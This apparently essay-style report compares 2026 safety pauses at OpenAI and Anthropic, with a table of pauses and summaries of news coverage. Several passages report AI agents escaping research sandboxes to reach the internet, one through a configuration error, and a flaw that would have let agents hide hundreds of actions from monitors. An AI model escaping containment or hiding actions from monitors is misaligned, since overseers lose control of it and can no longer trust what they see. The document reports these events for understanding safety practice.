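OpenAI's framework gives priority to severe risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable". There may be no warning before an instantaneous catastrophe, and even an early sign of irremediable harm may come too late for the people already affected. Safeguards in place before exposure therefore matter most for both kinds of risk, just as flutter calculations matter most when damping could collapse between two test points.

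Extra time can also let researchers improve a system, whether or not any harm appears. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk of superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They disagree about how long the research will take, and knowing how long earlier harms took to appear can't settle that.

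### The pauses of 2026

| Developer and time | Work paused | Length | Purpose of the pause | Had it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Secure research systems and extend monitoring | Yes, by 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber tests and high-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Tighten isolation and install a new classifier | Mostly, by 31 August |
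| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Test for escape routes and repair them | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Improve alignment and protect the weights | Due to end in January at the earliest |

Repair and preparation best explain the length of these pauses. None of the companies tied its pause to the time a harm would take to appear.

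Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause OpenAI announced in August as the company's first in AI development over safety concerns. The company used the time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring. Some other work stayed on hold after the two weeks until staff had moved it to more secure systems. The hold on OpenAI's largest planned run was more like dose escalation, because it depended on results from smaller runs.

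CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic resumed external cyber tests after several weeks. The company's new classifier blocks an attempted escape before the model can act, ends the task and alerts a person. A Russian news report, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), says that most reinforcement learning had restarted by the end of August. Some high-risk environments remained closed until staff had reviewed them or updated the classifier.

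OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after an agent used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

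The eleven-day pause was much shorter than the 55 days OpenAI may have taken to record the Medicare break-in. A pause based on the expected detection lag would probably have been longer. But waiting alone would not have exposed the software flaws, which an active search found within days.

The evidence that the repairs worked comes mainly from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes.

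Anthropic wanted its November delay to provide time to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei applies the six weeks to training the next model, though CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats them as a delay in releasing one. Anthropic was separately holding back some releases until its misuse classifiers improved.

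Six weeks was a minimum, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original start date, can't tell when training begins, and have to accept the company's judgement of when the work is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.
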